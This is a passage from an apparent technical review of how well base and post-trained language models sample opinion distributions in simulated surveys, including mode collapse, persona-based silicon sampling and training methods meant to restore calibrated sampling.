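| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

In both models, the error grew with the size of the update, and it kept growing when the update was made larger than in the released version. This is strong evidence that the weights, and not only the prompts, are responsible. For Qwen2.5, the prompt may still account for some of the original difference, because the post-trained model scored 0.540 with the chat prompt and 0.459 with the solved examples.

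The two models seem to fail in different ways. A perfect sampler would give the most likely answer a probability of 0.46 on average over these five targets. Post-trained Qwen2.5 gave its most likely answer 0.85, so it was clearly too concentrated. OLMo-2 after SFT gave its most likely answer 0.48, close to the right average, yet it was further from the targets than its base model. It may have been too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others, or put too much probability on the wrong options. A higher TV after training is therefore not always evidence of mode collapse.

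More training doesn't necessarily cause the decline. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model after further pretraining on a very large amount of text with no instruction data. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

Studies of written text find a similar loss of variety, but they differ on when in training most of it occurs. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's continuations of the same poem differed in meaning, using the stages of Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came during SFT, before preference training, so typicality bias in the preference data can't have caused that part. Familiar wording in the SFT examples might have had a similar effect, but Zhang and colleagues' formula does not cover that stage.

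*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, on 15 tasks. SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line, which the paper links to training replies from only two teacher models. The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think model and had lost only 38% by the end of that stage, so further supervised training on different data had restored some diversity. DPO then reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think, although it slightly increased diversity on a few mathematics and coding tasks. Both lines finished with similar diversity.

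Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found less diverse summaries after RLHF but no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks. Results on text diversity are only indirect evidence about surveys, because a model could word its answer differently every time and still express the same opinion.

### The effect on survey questions

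Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on seven datasets, most of which record how people's answers are distributed. They also propose a training method to restore the variety lost in post-training. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution, where lower is better. Urn is a synthetic test about random draws, and the averages cover all seven datasets.

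| Model | GlobalOpinionQA, base | GlobalOpinionQA, post-trained | Urn, base | Urn, post-trained | Average, base | Average, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.083 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.075 | 0.273 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.150 |

The post-trained model was further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all except Llama on Urn. Averaged over the three families, post-trained models were further from the target on every dataset. Llama-3.1-8B was also the model that improved after post-training on Jang and colleagues' test with a 70/30 target. Both tests have known odds, and on such tests post-training may help a model use the information in the prompt. Llama also mostly worsened less than Gemma and Qwen on the other datasets, so its post-training may have been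 milder.

Sorensen and colleagues attribute much of the decline to overly concentrated answers, and another of their tests fits this explanation. They asked models to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's answers to other questions. Post-training slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models, from about 42% to 40% for Gemma and Llama, and by half a percentage point for Qwen. It also made Gemma and Qwen much more certain of their guesses. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.015 to 0.223 for Gemma and from 0.020 to 0.191 for Qwen, but only from 0.012 to 0.024 for Llama.

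### Base models are also poor samplers

The base models scored better but were still inaccurate samplers. On Jang and colleagues' five targets, a model that ignored the stated percentages and chose every option equally often would have a mean TV of 0.18, or about 0.20 with the chance error of 200 draws. The three base models averaged about the same, at 0.19 to 0.20. They did better than an even split on the 70/30 target, so they made some use of the percentages when there were only two options. On the two uneven five-option targets, their TVs were between 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.40 and 0.30 for an even split.

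Tests with equal target probabilities are even less informative about this ability. In Gu and colleagues' random-digit experiment, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a TV of about 0.12 from an even distribution, and the post-trained version about 0.77. The post-trained model's answers were much more concentrated, but the base model's low TV doesn't prove that it could follow an uneven target, because any model with flat probabilities would do well. The distance measures for opinion surveys also give better scores to flat answers than to concentrated ones, so part of the base models' advantage on GlobalOpinionQA may come from flatness rather than better knowledge of each country.

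Base models also often don't answer the question. In Sorensen and colleagues' survey tests, which gave no solved examples, base models put only about half their probability on valid answers and the rest on other continuations of the text. The researchers rescaled the valid part to sum to 1 before computing the divergence, as most such studies do. A base model that gave the four Pew options probabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 would therefore get a perfect score against the 40/30/20/10 group. If the invalid half counted as a fifth answer that nobody in the group gave, the TV would be 0.50. In a simulation that drew answers repeatedly, about half the calls would produce nothing usable.

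But rescaling can't explain the whole difference between base and post-trained models. Given Ansari's two solved examples, many base models put over 85% of their probability on valid numbers. The OLMo-2-7B base model put 99.5% there, and its TV from an even distribution was 0.063, compared with 0.520 for the post-trained version. Rescaling discarded only 0.5% of the base model's probability, so it could hardly have changed the result.

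In another test by Sorensen and colleagues, solved examples also determined whether base or post-trained models gave more different valid answers. The researchers set 22 tasks with many correct answers and counted how many different valid answers each model produced in 100 attempts. With only a description of the task, base models averaged 6 and post-trained models 12, because most of the base models' attempts were invalid. With three examples added, base models averaged 44 and post-trained models 21. A researcher who wants the wider spread of a base model therefore has to show it examples of valid answers, and should check that the choice of examples doesn't shift the answers.

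## Surveys simulated with one model call per respondent

Most simulated surveys rely on the model's ability to sample, which post-training tends to damage. The researcher describes one respondent to the model, asks a question, records a single answer, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of respondents. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found 75 preprints since 2023 that simulate human respondents with language models, and 66 of them collected the answers in separate calls.

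### The procedure and its assumption

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022) and called it silicon sampling. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, they wrote a short first-person description, or persona, with details such as age, race, party and church attendance. OpenAI's GPT-3 then completed the text. In the study of voting, the text ended with "I voted for", and GPT-3 supplied the candidate.

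The personas are meant to correct for the fact that people who write online are not a cross-section of voters. Argyle and colleagues took the mix of people from a representative survey and only the opinions from the model:

$$P(V) = \sum_b P(V \mid b)\,P(b)$$

Here b is a persona, P(b) is its share of the population, and P(V | b) is the model's probability of vote V for that persona. A researcher who records one answer per persona also needs each answer to be a random draw from P(V | b). Argyle and colleagues expected the overall distribution to match the human one in a large enough sample, because the software picks each completion at random. They did not expect an individual simulated respondent to match its human counterpart.

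That was a reasonable expectation for GPT-3, a base model. Later researchers used the same procedure with post-trained chatbots, which often assign nearly all the probability to one answer.

In the voting study, Argyle and colleagues read the probabilities of the two candidates instead of drawing votes at random. They counted a persona as a Republican voter if the Republican's probability was above 0.50, deliberately keeping only each persona's more likely vote. For the 2016 election, the simulated vote matched the participant's own vote in 87% of cases. The figure was 97% for strong partisans but only 62% for pure independents, and it fell to 53% for independents in 2020. Dropping the less likely answer makes little difference when a persona nearly determines the vote, as "strong Republican" does, but few survey questions have such a good predictor.

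### Good totals with bad groups

Suppose half the personas in a simulated survey should each have a 60% chance of answering yes to a question and a 40% chance of answering no. The table shows the results for two possible splits in the other half if every persona always gives its more likely answer.

| Split in the second half | True total, yes | Total after collapse | True gap between halves | Gap after collapse |
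|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/55 | 52.5% | 50% | 15 points | 100 points |
| 55/45 | 57.5% | 100% | 5 points | 0 points |

The total is nearly right in the first row, with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.025, but badly wrong in the second, with a TV of 0.425. The simulated halves are equally poor in both rows, with a TV of 0.40 for one half and 0.45 for the other. The first row's total is close only because the errors in its two halves happen to cancel. Adding more personas of the same kinds would not help, since the collapsed total is the share of personas for whom yes is the more likely answer.

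Collapse also changes where the variation comes from. In the first row, about 98% of the true variance is among people who share a persona, and only 2% comes from the difference between the halves. After collapse, all of it comes from that difference. The total variance has hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only the overall mean and variance would miss the problem.

Good agreement with human data doesn't prove that the personas contributed to it, either. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared how well simulated samples and one half of the human data predicted the correlations in the other half. The simulations that most often beat the human half mostly used little or no demographic information.

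### Simulated answers to Pew's questions

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered options. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked every persona each question once at temperature 1. The pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from Pew's percentages. When GPT-4o instead wrote percentages for the whole population, in one call per question and without personas, the TV was 0.22. Chance explains little of the 0.46, because 100 random draws from Pew's own percentages would have an average TV of at most about 0.08.

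To test whether the calls were random draws, the researchers took 20 of the questions and five personas and repeated each of the 100 combinations 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 combinations, and gave one answer in more than 90% of calls in 80. A persona with a 90% chance of giving a particular answer would give it 50 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts. Some real people are that predictable on some questions, but it is hard to believe that this would be true of more than half of these combinations.

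The poor match might have come from using the wrong mix of personas, so Jang and colleagues reran the test with personas based on people who had answered each question, drawn using Pew's survey weights. The total variation distance was 0.484, slightly worse than before, though the difference could be due to chance.

Another possible explanation is that one method prompts GPT-4o about individuals and the other about the population. GPT-4o could estimate roughly how Americans as a whole answer a question but poorly estimate how a 60-year-old Republican with a degree and a low income would answer. Having it write percentages for each persona, then averaging them, would separate this problem from poor sampling.

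Jang and colleagues argue that missing knowledge is not the cause, because a question's error under one method was unrelated to its error under the other (a correlation of 0.008). But the errors could also be unrelated because the two prompts drew on different knowledge. They also found that GPT-4o's written percentages were more accurate than its personas even on the 25 questions where those percentages were least accurate (a TV of 0.339, compared with 0.494 for the personas). A researcher who wants only the population's percentages therefore has little reason to simulate individuals with this model.

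### Does varying the prompt recover the target?

Some simulations need separate respondents, for instance when each simulated person later talks to others. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt between calls, without adding calls. Each call uses one of four option orders, one of three question wordings and one of three positions for the persona, all chosen at random. The table gives the average TV distance from Pew's percentages.

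| Model | Fixed prompt | Varied prompt | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.436 | 0.276 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.525 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 0.304 | 0.240 |

For GPT-4o, the error fell by 21%. In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing only the order of the options produced 60% of the improvement, changing only the wording produced 56%, and changing both produced nearly all of it. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words produced 13%, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15%.

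A lower TV is weak evidence that the varied answers are the right ones. Compared with a collapsed model, almost any added spread improves the score, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that reordering options can push a model's answers towards a uniform distribution. If a model tends to pick whichever option is listed third, shuffling the list will scatter its answers without making any of them more informed. The method can also worsen the score, as it did on eight two-option questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's TV rose from 0.150 to 0.222.

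Jang and colleagues offer several tests to show that the new variation is more than noise. One measures the total variation distance (TV) between the pooled answers and the percentages that the same model writes. For Qwen3-8B, this TV fell from 0.507 to 0.291 with varied prompts. The pooled answers were then closer to the written percentages than to a uniform distribution, where the TV was 0.360.

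Flattening the answers could by itself produce the same result. Suppose a model writes 40/30/20/10 but always answers "a great deal". Replacing half its answers with uniform guesses changes their distribution to 62.5/12.5/12.5/12.5. Their TV from the written percentages drops from 0.60 to 0.25, which is smaller than their TV of 0.375 from uniform. This test therefore can't be used to distinguish recovered knowledge from noise.

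Comparing political parties gives better evidence, because random noise would blur the difference between Democratic and Republican personas. With varied prompts, GPT-4o's personas differed significantly by party on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. On the 25 questions with enough data from both parties, the correlation between the simulated party gaps and Pew's rose from 0.573 to 0.678, and the simulated gap had the right sign on 19 questions, up from 16. This suggests some of the added variation is real, but a change of three questions in 25 is small, and considerable error remains, with GPT-4o's TV still at 0.36.

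### Low variance in earlier and newer studies

According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated surveys can match human averages while varying too little and giving different regression estimates. Collapse could cause all three results. In the first row of the two-group example, it widens the gap between groups from 15 points to 100 but barely moves the average. A regression on group membership estimates that gap, so its estimate would change too.

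*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' answers varied little within a topic and were strongly biased, but that the bias changed unpredictably from one topic to the next. Collapse would also produce this pattern. In the second row of the example, a model with accurate probabilities for every persona appears biased towards yes by 42.5 points, and on a question where no was slightly ahead, it would appear biased towards no. The models' underlying probabilities may also have been biased, but we can't tell from counts of collapsed answers.

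Lam and colleagues found the same problem with a newer model, GPT-5.4, which had come closest to the stated percentages in Jang and colleagues' sampling tests. They gave it 14 demographic details about each of 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey and simulated each person 30 times. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones. On seven of the 19 questions about whether an action is justifiable, the average simulated answer was 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, so practically every simulated respondent chose "never justifiable". The human average for benefits fraud was 2.51.

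Such a narrow spread is especially risky for anyone using simulated answers to plan a real survey, because the number of people needed to estimate an average with a given precision is proportional to the variance. If the simulated answers had half the true standard deviation, the researcher would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Putting the whole questionnaire in a single call per respondent was faster and cheaper, but Lam and colleagues found that it had largely the same weaknesses as separate calls.

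The total variance of simulated answers can also look fairly normal when a model's answers barely vary for a given persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) simulated 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the real ones. Among people, the persona explained 19% of the variance in answers. In the simulations, it explained variance equal to 62% of the human total with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Asking again with the same persona added variance equal to only 12% of what the persona left unexplained in people.

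Their figures imply that the total variance of the simulated answers was roughly 90% of the human variance for Gemini and 65% for GPT-5-mini. The personas differed a good deal because they included personal values and came from 28 countries. As in the first row of the two-group example, differences between personas replaced differences among people who share a persona.

Suchecki and Florès also compared each simulated answer with that of the person behind the persona, and found correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A perfect sampler would reach only 0.19, the share of variance that the persona explains, because its answer and the person's would be independent draws from the persona's distribution. A model that always gave the persona's average answer would reach 0.44. Matching individuals is thus a poor test of whether a simulation has the right spread, since it rewards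 a model for giving the average answer every time.

Simulated respondents can match the human spread on every question and still be unrealistic as a group, because people's answers to different questions are correlated. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated one. On two American surveys, every language model left more of the human range uncovered than a sample of real respondents would. Under the main settings, they all did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the human percentages. Changing the temperature, reasoning effort or sample size did not make any language model do as well as a simple statistical model fitted to the human data.

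## Whether repairing the sampling raises the opinion score

Improving a model's sampling and then measuring its opinion score again can show how much of a poor score comes from poor sampling. Training on coin flips and dice teaches a model nothing about Democrats or Mongolians, so if it then matches those groups better, something other than missing knowledge was lowering its score. Training on survey answers can't separate the two causes, because it may teach the model both what the groups think and how to vary its answers.

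Even the coin-flip test can mislead, because a flatter spread of answers scores better whether or not the model has learned to sample. Suppose two models each always give one answer to the Pew question, and the group splits 40/30/20/10. If asked for percentages, one model would write 35/30/20/15 and the other 10/20/30/40. The table shows each model's total variation distance (TV) from the group before and after two kinds of training.

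| Percentages the model would write | Same answer every time | Draws that follow its own percentages | All options equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35/30/20/15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models score higher with either calibrated sampling or flattening, but only calibrated sampling shows that one of them is much better informed. Flattening gives them the same score, which makes the misinformed model look better than it should. A researcher therefore has to check that the trained model can follow uneven targets and that its draws have moved towards its own written percentages.

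### Training on mathematical distributions

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models on prompts that contain no information about people. Each prompt asks for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. The 1,988 training prompts covered 24 families of distributions, such as the normal and the binomial, and another 12 families were used only for testing. One of those 12 was a choice among six outcomes with stated, uneven probabilities, which is similar to a survey question with the answer percentages given in the prompt.

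They used 12 post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

Their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, has two versions. The soft-target version trains the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the target is 12 with probability 40%, 15 with 30%, 20 with 20% and 27 with 10%, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 70% and 2 with 30%. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 57% (40/70) and 5 with 43%. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from these probabilities to the model's own.

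The hard-target version trains the model on a number drawn from the target distribution, as it would on any example answer. A single draw carries far less information than a full set of probabilities, so this version used about ten times as many training steps. The two versions were about equally accurate.

On most models, training cut the Wasserstein distance from the target by a median factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B on the 12 new families, the distance, scaled by the width of each target, fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft targets and 0.116 with hard ones. For ten of the twelve models, both trained versions beat the original even when the researchers picked its best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results.

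A comparison with an earlier training method suggests that learning to sample involves more than flattening the distribution of answers. The earlier method, from *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), trains a model to choose evenly among listed answers, such as fruits or dates. When Baldelli and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, the distance on the 12 new families fell only to 0.196, about a third of the improvement from soft targets. They think the even targets are the reason, because training on them doesn't teach a model to follow an uneven split.

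The training also made most of the models give more varied answers to ordinary requests. When asked repeatedly for a random city, animal or similar item, Qwen3-14B gave a different answer in 49% of replies after soft-target training, up from 11%. The share rose significantly for eight of the twelve models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. These requests have no target distribution, so more varied answers are not necessarily more accurate.

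Another test did have a target, although the prompt didn't give it as a list of probabilities. Models wrote medical multiple-choice questions and had to spread the correct answers roughly evenly over A, B, C and D. After soft-target training, Qwen3-14B's TV from an even spread fell from 0.284 to 0.184, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 0.066 to 0.187. Seven models also produced fewer questions in a usable format. Flattening alone would produce an even spread, so the improvements are weak evidence that the models can sample from an unstated opinion distribution.

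Baldelli and colleagues show that training without any group information can improve sampling, but none of their tests used opinion data, so they do not show that it raises an opinion score. The training also lowered performance elsewhere, most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

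### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to sample. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method in which the model answers the same prompt many times and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

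A single random draw is neither correct nor incorrect, so the reward can't simply record correctness as it can on a mathematics problem. Giving every answer in a batch the same score, based on how far the whole batch is from the target, achieves nothing, because each score equals the batch average and subtracting that average leaves zero.

Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer its own reward, the witness advantage:

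$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

Here x_i is the answer, q(x_i) is its target probability, and p̂_{-i}(x_i) is the share of the *other* answers in the batch that match it. The reward is positive for an answer that appears too rarely in the batch and negative for one that appears too often.

Suppose the target is the 40/30/20/10 split and the model answers the Pew question 11 times, nine times with "a great deal" and twice with "some". For each "a great deal", eight of the other ten answers match, so its reward is 2 × (0.40 − 0.80), or −0.80. For each "some", one of the other ten matches, so its reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.10), or +0.40. The batch average is −0.58. GRPO subtracts this average, leaving −0.22 for each "a great deal" and +0.98 for each "some", so training shifts probability towards "some".

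The formula leaves out the answer being scored because every answer agrees with itself, and counting that agreement would push the model to concentrate. If the average isn't subtracted, the expected training step reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's, which is zero only when they match. Subtracting the average brings back a slight pull towards concentration. Arabi and colleagues prove that, with batches of 64, this pull moves the best solution by a TV of at most 0.016. For the example group, the model would aim for about 40.2/30.1/19.9/9.8.

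The size of the reward matters mainly for rare answers. When the researchers kept only its sign, training worked about as well on most distributions but failed on those with many unlikely outcomes. If an outcome's target probability was 0.1%, training would keep raising its probability until it reached about 1.1%. Few survey options are that rare, so using only the sign might be good enough for opinions.

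This method cannot train a model that gives the same answer every time. If all 11 answers were "a great deal", each would receive −1.20, and subtracting the average, also −1.20, would leave zero. GPT-4o's scores on the 70/30 target implied one B in about 2.5 million calls, so only about one batch of 64 in 40,000 would contain a B. Training such a model would have to begin with prompts on which its answers still vary, or with another method that first makes its answers more varied.

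The model that Arabi and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, still had some variety. They first trained it on 80 targets from five mathematical families, including biased coins. This took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). For comparison, they trained another copy with cross-entropy, a supervised loss that compares the model's probability for every outcome with the stated probability. The table shows the median excess TV (the error beyond that of a perfect sampler) and the accuracy on two general tests, MMLU for academic knowledge and IFEval for following instructions. The first two rows leave out the Zipf family, which has many rare outcomes.

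| Test | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Five new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy fitted familiar distributions better but seriously damaged the model's other abilities. The training setup may be the cause. The GRPO runs penalized moving away from the original model, while the cross-entropy run had no such penalty and used a learning rate five times as high. The researchers acknowledge that they did not tune the cross-entropy run to protect other abilities. The soft-target loss of Baldelli and colleagues has the same ideal solution as cross-entropy, but their small adapters generally did less harm, and some of their larger models improved on general benchmarks.

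Arabi and colleagues also found that a model's average error can fall without the model learning to follow instructions. They trained one copy on a single target, a geometric distribution with a success probability of 0.551. This training removed 33% of the excess TV on the five new families, the same as training on fifteen families. Most of the improvement came from one family with a similar shape and one other, and the model became worse on two of the remaining families. It also did not adjust to the parameter stated in the prompt, and its excess TV on geometric targets was 0.44 when the prompt gave a success probability of 0.155.

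An opinion score could rise in the same way. If most groups' answers to a set of questions have a similar shape, a model can raise its score by producing that shape whichever group the prompt names.

The models in these experiments, like those of Baldelli and colleagues, were not trained on opinion data. Arabi and colleagues tested their models on mathematical distributions and general abilities but reported no survey results for them.

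### Opinion questions with and without the percentages

For their opinion experiments, Arabi and colleagues trained the same small model on 1,600 other prompts. Half described an urn and gave the proportions of its colours. The other half gave a GlobalOpinionQA question with the answer percentages for a country. The task in every prompt was to make one draw.

They tested the model on new urns, on GlobalOpinionQA questions held out of training, and on the book preferences from Meister and colleagues' benchmark, a task absent from training. They also tested it on the urn and GlobalOpinionQA prompts without the stated probabilities, so the model had to work out the distribution from the urn's contents or the respondent's country. The table gives the median excess TV, and the last column gives the range over three training runs.

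| Test prompts | Untrained | Trained | Excess TV removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, proportions stated | 0.33 | 0.04 | 80–91% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, percentages stated | 0.26 | 0.03 | 86–92% |
| Book preferences, percentages stated | 0.48 | 0.15 | 61–72% |
| Urns and GlobalOpinionQA, probabilities removed | 0.31 | 0.11 | 56–69% |

In the first three rows, the prompt supplies all the knowledge the model needs, so the improvement must be in following and sampling from a stated distribution. The books result shows that this skill carries over to a different kind of question. The trained model also beat the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters, on all four tests. Llama's excess TV on stated GlobalOpinionQA percentages was 0.10.

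The last row is the closest to an ordinary opinion benchmark, but better sampling may not explain its improvement, because the training also included information about the groups. The 800 opinion prompts paired countries with real answer percentages, and although the test questions were new, the researchers did not hold out countries. The model may have learned, for example, that people in a particular country tend to give conservative answers to moral questions, or that their answers are usually lopsided.

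The last row also combines two different tasks. A model can calculate the probabilities for an urn by counting the balls, but GlobalOpinionQA requires knowledge of the country. Since the test set had 200 prompts of each kind, the combined median could fall sharply even if only the urn results improved. If every urn prompt had a smaller error than every opinion prompt, the median would lie between the worst urn result and the best opinion result, and the errors on the other opinion prompts would not affect it.

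The urns probably did contribute a lot, judging by a comparison with GPT-4. In the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's written percentages had an average TV of 0.279 on GlobalOpinionQA. An excess TV of 0.11 would be surprising for a model with 1.5 billion parameters working from its own knowledge of each country. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies selected different questions and averaged their results differently. Separate figures for the two halves would show how much the opinion answers improved.

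This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points, more than chance would explain, while the change in its IFEval score was small enough to be chance. The MMLU loss is small compared with the improvement in sampling, but training on mathematical distributions alone had left MMLU almost unchanged.

### Training on people's answers

Sorensen and colleagues deliberately included human variation in their training data. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and replaces the usual chat training. The data come from more than 40 sources and include people's opinions and preferences, random draws from numerical distributions, and collections of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a particular form.

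A training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several inputs and outputs in random order. For a survey, the inputs could be the questions and the outputs one person's answers. The loss counts only the outputs. When the model predicts the person's first answer, it has only the description and the question, so it does best by giving each option a probability equal to its frequency among people who fit the description. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones to adjust its probabilities to this person.

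In a fifth of the examples, the method leaves out the description and doesn't count the first output. Training goes through the data only once, which encourages the model to learn how answers vary. Repeated passes could teach it to memorise one person's answer.

Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on new data with their task of predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better.

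| Model | Loss, base | Loss, Spectrum Tuning | Loss, usual post-training | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, Spectrum Tuning | Accuracy, usual post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.50 | 1.36 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.74 | 1.48 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 44.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

One Gemma model has a loss of 4.10, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 2% for the person's actual answer. Another has a loss of 1.36, which corresponds to about 26%. The two models differ by only 2.2 points in how often their top answer is right, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from how they divide the probability among the options.

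The improvement over the base models is harder to interpret. Spectrum Tuning teaches a model to put its probability on valid answers, while a base model also gives some to other continuations of the text. If the Gemma base model had put 13% of its probability on invalid text, redistributing that share proportionally among the valid answers would have lowered the loss by 0.14, the whole improvement. Qwen's accuracy also rose by 3.2 points, so Spectrum Tuning may have taught that model something about how people's attitudes are related.

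Sorensen and colleagues report that Spectrum Tuning also improved distributional alignment on datasets outside the training sources. To their knowledge, it is the first method to outperform the base models on this measure. The training data included none of the test surveys, but it did include many other human opinions and random draws like those from an urn. The improvement could therefore come from better sampling, from keeping to valid answers, or from general knowledge of how opinions divide.

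Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models, using small adapters, on answers from the same three surveys they wanted to match. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated their answers more often than people do. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level, a collision ratio of 1, on all three surveys.

These results count against the idea that language models are bound to vary too little, and so does an experiment on computer code. The researchers compared the structure of models' programs with that of programs by people. One model's collision ratio was as low as 0.74, which means too much variety, and another's was as high as 1.64, which means too little. Fine-tuning on human programs moved the models towards 1 from both directions, so it reduced variety in some models and increased it in others.

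But the collision ratio measures only spread. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if a model's full distribution is close to a group's, its spread must be close too. For the example group, whose collision probability is 0.30, a KL divergence of 0.01 guarantees a model value between 0.20 and 0.40. The reverse doesn't hold, so a ratio near 1 can't show that the fine-tuned models have learned the groups' opinions. If they have, they could have learned the opinions and the sampling together from survey data.

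Skobelev and colleagues also cite a study by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its overall results more realistic on surveys outside the training data. This is more informative than success on questions from the training data, because the model couldn't have memorised the new answers. It could still have learned general facts about the respondents, such as which attitudes usually go with which party.

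After Kambhatla and colleagues corrected models' outputs with a regression trained on survey answers, repeated draws and written percentages scored nearly the same. This doesn't show that poor sampling caused the original difference, because on the World Values Survey the regression may have replaced the models' answers with its own predictions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model only on coins, urns and numbers and then asked it survey questions without stating the percentages. Baldelli and colleagues did this training but not the survey test. Arabi and colleagues tested opinions without stating the percentages, but only after training that included real opinion percentages, and they combined the results with those for urns.

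The experiment would take little compute. Arabi and colleagues' opinion runs took about 2.5 hours each on one GPU, and a new run would only have to replace the 800 opinion prompts with more urns or other stated odds. Baldelli and colleagues' soft-target training took a median of under two minutes per model on four GPUs. Most of the work would be in the survey test, which needs a few hundred draws for each question and group.

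The urns would have to include uneven splits, since practice on even ones teaches a model little about following a 40/30/20/10 target. The researchers would also need to record the model's written percentages before and after training. If sampling was the main problem, the model's draws should move most of the way towards its written percentages, and those percentages should hardly change. More accurate written percentages after training would suggest that something other than sampling had improved.

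They would also need a comparison with flattening. They could raise the untrained model's temperature until its answers vary as much as the trained model's, rescaling only the valid options so that the replies stay readable. If both versions scored equally well, the improvement would be due to greater variety alone. Real sampling should do better than flattening and preserve the differences between groups, for example by giving Democrats and Republicans different distributions on questions that divide them.

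The result could depend on how the survey prompt is worded. A model that has learned to draw a random number on request may still treat "answer as a Democrat" as a request for the most likely answer and give the same reply every time. The researchers would have to ask each question once in the usual form and once with an explicit request for a random draw from the group's answers. If the score rose only with the explicit request, the model would have learned to sample but not to do so when given the usual survey prompt.

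## What the score measures once sampling is taken out

A model that writes out percentages does not have to draw answers at random, so any error in them has another cause. In the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, the best written percentages had an average total variation distance (TV) of about 0.23 from the human answers. When Jang and colleagues stated the percentages in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote them back with a TV of only 0.03. Such a model can evidently write percentages accurately once it has them, so most of the 0.23 comes from errors about the groups' opinions.

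Some of that error may still come from difficulty turning knowledge into numbers. GPT-4o only had to copy its percentages, whereas a model trained on thousands of comments by Republicans has to estimate a share from them. A model may also hedge by writing 50/50 when it can't tell whether a group splits 80/20 or 20/80, which would help explain why written percentages tend to be too even.

Another part of the 0.23 is noise in the human data, because each book has few ratings. Even a model that matched the true preferences exactly would have a TV of about 0.16 on the books, or about 0.05 averaged over the three datasets. This noise is also part of the best written score for the books, 0.207, and of the uniform guess's 0.223. If the noise is independent of the model's own error, their squares roughly add, which would put the model about 0.13 from the true preferences and the uniform guess about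 0.16.

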